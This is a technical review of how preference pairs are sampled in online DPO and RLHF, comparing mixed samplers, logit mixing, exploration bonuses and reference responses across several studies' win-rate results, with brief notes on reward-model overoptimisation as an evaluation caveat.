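Training starts at π0, where no error exceeds 1. After T updates, the largest error is at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling of pairs and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixed sampler that Shi and colleagues propose. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the uniform bound takes 29 updates to get that low. In an example with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, uniform sampling reduces the error by no more than a constant factor per update, so the samplers themselves differ in speed, not only their bounds.

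The mixed sampler works by cancelling the slope of the logistic curve. In each update, a response a moves according to the gap between the true and predicted probabilities that it beats each opponent c. For small errors this gap is about σ′(a,c)·δ(a,c), where σ′ is the slope at their reward difference. If the learner gives each pair a weight w and uses step size s (in suitable units), the new error is about

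δ(a,b) − s Σ [w(a,c)σ′(a,c)δ(a,c) − w(b,c)σ′(b,c)δ(b,c)], summed over c.

If w = 1/σ′, the weights cancel the slopes. Since δ(a,c) − δ(b,c) = δ(a,b), the sum is K·δ(a,b). A step of 1/K therefore removes the error except for terms of order δ². Each update squares a small error, up to a constant factor, which gives the double exponential convergence.

For a reward difference z,

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

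The learner can produce these weights by mixing two kinds of pair. Uniform pairs give the constant 2, and pairs with one response drawn in proportion to exp(R⋆) and the other in proportion to exp(−R⋆) give the exponentials. Since R⋆ is unknown, the practical sampler uses R̂. The weights are nearly uniform when rewards have a narrow range. In the running example, the ideal sampler compares the third response with the first only about 20% more often than it compares either with the second.

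The advantage of mixed sampling is less clear when gradients are noisy. If the noise has size ν below 1/576, in normalised units, the mixed samplers reach a typical error of at most 14ν after about log(1/ν) updates. The version based on R̂ must also discard some of its most uneven pairs. Shi and colleagues don't determine whether uniform sampling does worse under noise, so their theory doesn't show that mixed sampling needs fewer labels.

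### Mixing logits

No one can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version replaces the uniform distribution with one close to the current policy π, where errors affect performance most. Some pairs then consist of two draws from π. In the others, the two responses come from

q₁ ∝ π^(3/2) π0^(−1/2) and q₂ ∝ π^(1/2) π0^(1/2).

If π is the Gibbs policy of R̂, then q₁ is proportional to π0 exp(1.5ηR̂) and q₂ to π0 exp(0.5ηR̂). So q₁ is farther from the reference π0 than the current policy π is, and q₂ is halfway between π0 and π. The table shows how often each pair occurs in the running example once π equals π⋆.

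| Pair | Both from π⋆ | One from π⋆, one from π0 | One from q₁, one from q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and first | 22% | 39% | 54% |
| Third and second | 27% | 4% | 20% |
| Second and first | 16% | 31% | 12% |
| Same response twice | 35% | 27% | 14% |

The new pairs waste fewer labels on repeats and still compare the two best responses fairly often. They also give some protection when the fit is wrong. If the learner estimates the rewards as 1, 1 and 0, the fitted policy produces the third response about once in 15,000 draws, q₂ about once in 1,200, and π0 once in 100.

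A language model generates text one token at a time, so Shi and colleagues approximate q₁ and q₂ by logit mixing. At each step, the current model and the reference model each compute a log probability for every possible next token. For q₁, the sampler multiplies the current model's value by 3/2 and subtracts half of the reference model's value. For q₂, it averages the two. It then converts the results back into probabilities and draws a token. This requires no extra training, but both models have to run during generation.

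Mixing logits only approximates the geometric mean of the two models' response distributions, because it normalises at every token rather than over complete responses. Suppose both models start with token A or B with equal probability. After A, both give the same probabilities to every continuation, but after B, one model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Responses then start with A 62.5% of the time under the exact geometric mean, but 50% of the time under logit mixing. The paper's justification covers only the most probable response, whereas its experiments sample at temperature 0.7.

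The practical sampler also departs from the theorem in two other ways. It weights responses by exp(±ηR̂/2) instead of exp(±R̂), so the two agree only at η = 2. It also uses a different share of q₁–q₂ pairs. For the reward margins that Shi and colleagues chose, 4 for Safe-RLHF and 1 for Iterative-Prompt, their formula gives shares of about 0.96 and 0.61, but they used 0.7 and 1. Swapping these two values would fit the formula better. With a share of 1, the Iterative-Prompt runs contained no plain on-policy pairs. In the paper's simulations with 20 responses, the uneven pairs matter more than the uniform ones but don't give a stable advantage by themselves.

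### What the samplers achieved

The win rates below are against the original model on 2,000 test prompts and are given with the standard deviation over three seeds. All seeds share the same first round.

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from π0 | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
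| Both from current policy | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 80.3 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Logit mixing | 71.9 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise gains of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points over vanilla DPO, which draws both responses from π0. Most of that improvement comes from sampling from the current policy rather than from mixing. Logit mixing beats ordinary on-policy pairs by 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF, well outside the spread between seeds. On Iterative-Prompt it gains 0.9 points, which could easily be seed variation.

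Every sampler gets the same number of labelled pairs, so this is the cleanest comparison available. But the same reward model labels the pairs and determines the win rates, so the test can't detect a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. The labels are also unusually informative, because the learner receives the probability that each response wins, computed from the reward model's scores, rather than just one winner per pair. The setup is therefore closer to the theorem's noiseless case than to human labelling.

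### New pairs or more passes over old ones

Kim and colleagues compare on-policy DPO with a control that trains repeatedly on the first round's pairs. On TL;DR, a task of summarising online posts, on-policy DPO improves substantially over five rounds. The control levels off early and gets worse after its first pass through the data. GPT-5-mini judges the win rates, so the improvement isn't just higher scores from the reward model that supplied the labels.

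On chat prompts, they report length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts the win rate for answer length.

| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.97 |
| Three passes over first-round pairs | 41.26 |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.83 |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.16 |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.44 |

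The on-policy learner finishes 4.2 points ahead, but it has seen three times as many labels by then. After one round, when both learners have seen the same labels, the control is 1.4 points ahead because of its extra passes. A fairer control would receive new pairs from the original model, π0, in every round, as Shi and colleagues' vanilla DPO does. That method still finishes 5.0 and 4.5 points behind on-policy sampling. Together the two studies make a good case that the current policy is a better source of pairs than π0, at least over a few rounds. Neither study measures how many labels sampling from the current policy saves, which is the quantity in Kim and colleagues' theorem.

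Their experiments also illustrate how π0 anchors the policy. In REBEL, a method that fits the policy directly to differences in reward scores, each round penalises distance from the previous policy instead of π0. Kim and colleagues predicted that this would gradually concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring responses. REBEL's AlpacaEval win rate peaks at 43.81 in round 3 and falls to 42.90 by round 5. A corrected version subtracts part of the reward already built into the policy from the new scores, and its win rate continues to improve, reaching 44.07. The result fits the prediction, but the differences are about a point, Kim and colleagues report no spread, and REBEL's penalty weight also changes over the first three rounds.

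*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, finds the opposite ranking when it compares offline and online DPO with the same external reward model. The online version generates 16 responses per prompt. Offline DPO rises to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stays there, while online DPO remains within 0.2 of the baseline and varies much more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and the next round's data then contain more of it.

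This explanation is consistent with the earlier analysis of biased judges. A fixed dataset contains the same labelling errors, but an error that is rare under π0 stays rare in the data. Reward models may also be less reliable outside English, which would help explain why Kim and colleagues saw no such problem.

### Adding an exploration bonus

In the SE-POPO experiments, Chen and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy and move the penalty's anchor to the new policy after each round. This setup doesn't test the sampler from the SE-POPO theorem, which keeps the opponent fixed for a whole interval. It also means that SE-POPO differs from the two baselines only in its bonus. The baselines are iterative DPO, which has no bonus, and XPO, the optimistic version of DPO that Xie and colleagues propose.

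| Method after three rounds | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 36.10 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 38.23 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 40.12 | 2,358 |

The reward model used in training also judges the responses to held-out prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that this setting is the closest to practice and that public benchmarks with a different judge offer little insight. In this setting, SE-POPO beats DPO by only one point, which could easily be noise because there were no repeated runs. Its advantage on AlpacaEval is four points, but Chen and colleagues chose the size of the bonus from five values according to performance on that benchmark, which favours SE-POPO and XPO there. The bonus is zero in the third round, so any benefit from it has to come from the first two.

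Jia reports much larger gains with PbPO, measured by accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. With LLaMA2-7B, the average rises from 48.4 after supervised training to 50.8 with online DPO, 57.1 with PbPO and 57.6 with a version of PbPO that scores individual tokens. The corresponding averages for Qwen2-7B are 63.6, 67.2, 71.8 and 72.4. The spread for individual benchmarks is at most 0.7 points. With LLaMA2-7B, PbPO reaches 52.7 after 100 rounds (3,200 labels), already higher than online DPO's result after 300 rounds.

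PbPO's implementation matches its theorem more closely than SE-POPO's does. Jia draws each pair from the two policies in the theorem, and the reward model is a linear layer on a frozen language model, as the linear theory requires. But the sampler explains only part of the gain. Removing the exploring policy and drawing both responses from the previous policy lowers final accuracy. Keeping the exploring policy but replacing the cautious policy update with ordinary reward fitting lowers it considerably more. The benchmarks measure correct answers, so the results don't show how often people or GPT-4 would prefer PbPO's responses.

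Choosing informative pairs may matter less with strong current models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random pair selection in online DPO, with a fixed labelling budget and a separate language model as the evaluator. It finds that random selection is hard to improve on. Because all the candidate responses come from the current policy, the study doesn't test whether adding responses from another source would help.

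### When reference responses help

Two of these studies directly compare on-policy pairs with pairs containing one reference response. Shi and colleagues make the comparison on two datasets, and Chen and colleagues make it in a separate experiment with iterative DPO. The table shows how far the pairs with a reference response lead the on-policy pairs in win rate over the original model, in percentage points, at the start and end of each round.

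| Round | Current policy's win rate over π0 at the start | Lead at the start | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF, round 3 | 70% | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, round 2 | about 78% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Iterative-Prompt, round 3 | 80% | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, round 3 | 87% | −0.1 | −1.8 |

Using reference responses improved results only where the current policy still lost 30% of its comparisons with π0, and worsened them where it won at least 80%. The theory of uninformative opponents predicts this pattern. At a win rate of 87%, a label provides at most about 46% as much information about the reward difference as a label from an even match. Chen and colleagues also observe that the reward distribution hardly changes between rounds 2 and 3 when one response comes from π0. Their table contradicts this, giving average round 3 rewards of −2.63 for on-policy pairs and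 −0.02 for mixed pairs. The two entries are probably swapped, because the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO.

Four rounds from three setups are weak evidence for a threshold, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much their results vary. Still, the pattern can reconcile the results without assuming that reference samples always help or always hurt. It could also explain why logit mixing did better on Safe-RLHF than either standard sampler, since its weaker response comes from a distribution that improves with the policy.

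None of the experiments measures regret over all the responses shown. Doing so would make reference samples look worse. On Iterative-Prompt, after two rounds of training with mixed pairs, the current policy's average reward on the training prompts was 2.15, and the original model's was −0.67. A pair with one response from each would average about 0.74, while two responses from the on-policy learner would average 2.00. If users had seen the third round's pairs, mixing would have lowered the average reward of those responses by about 1.25, and the resulting policy was no better.

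The experiments also provide little evidence about the failure that reference samples are meant to prevent. If a learner permanently lost the best response to 20 of the 2,000 test prompts, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point, which is within the spread between seeds on Iterative-Prompt. A direct test would use prompts that π0 rarely answers correctly, give every sampler the same number of labels, and count the prompts on which each learner still fails after many rounds.
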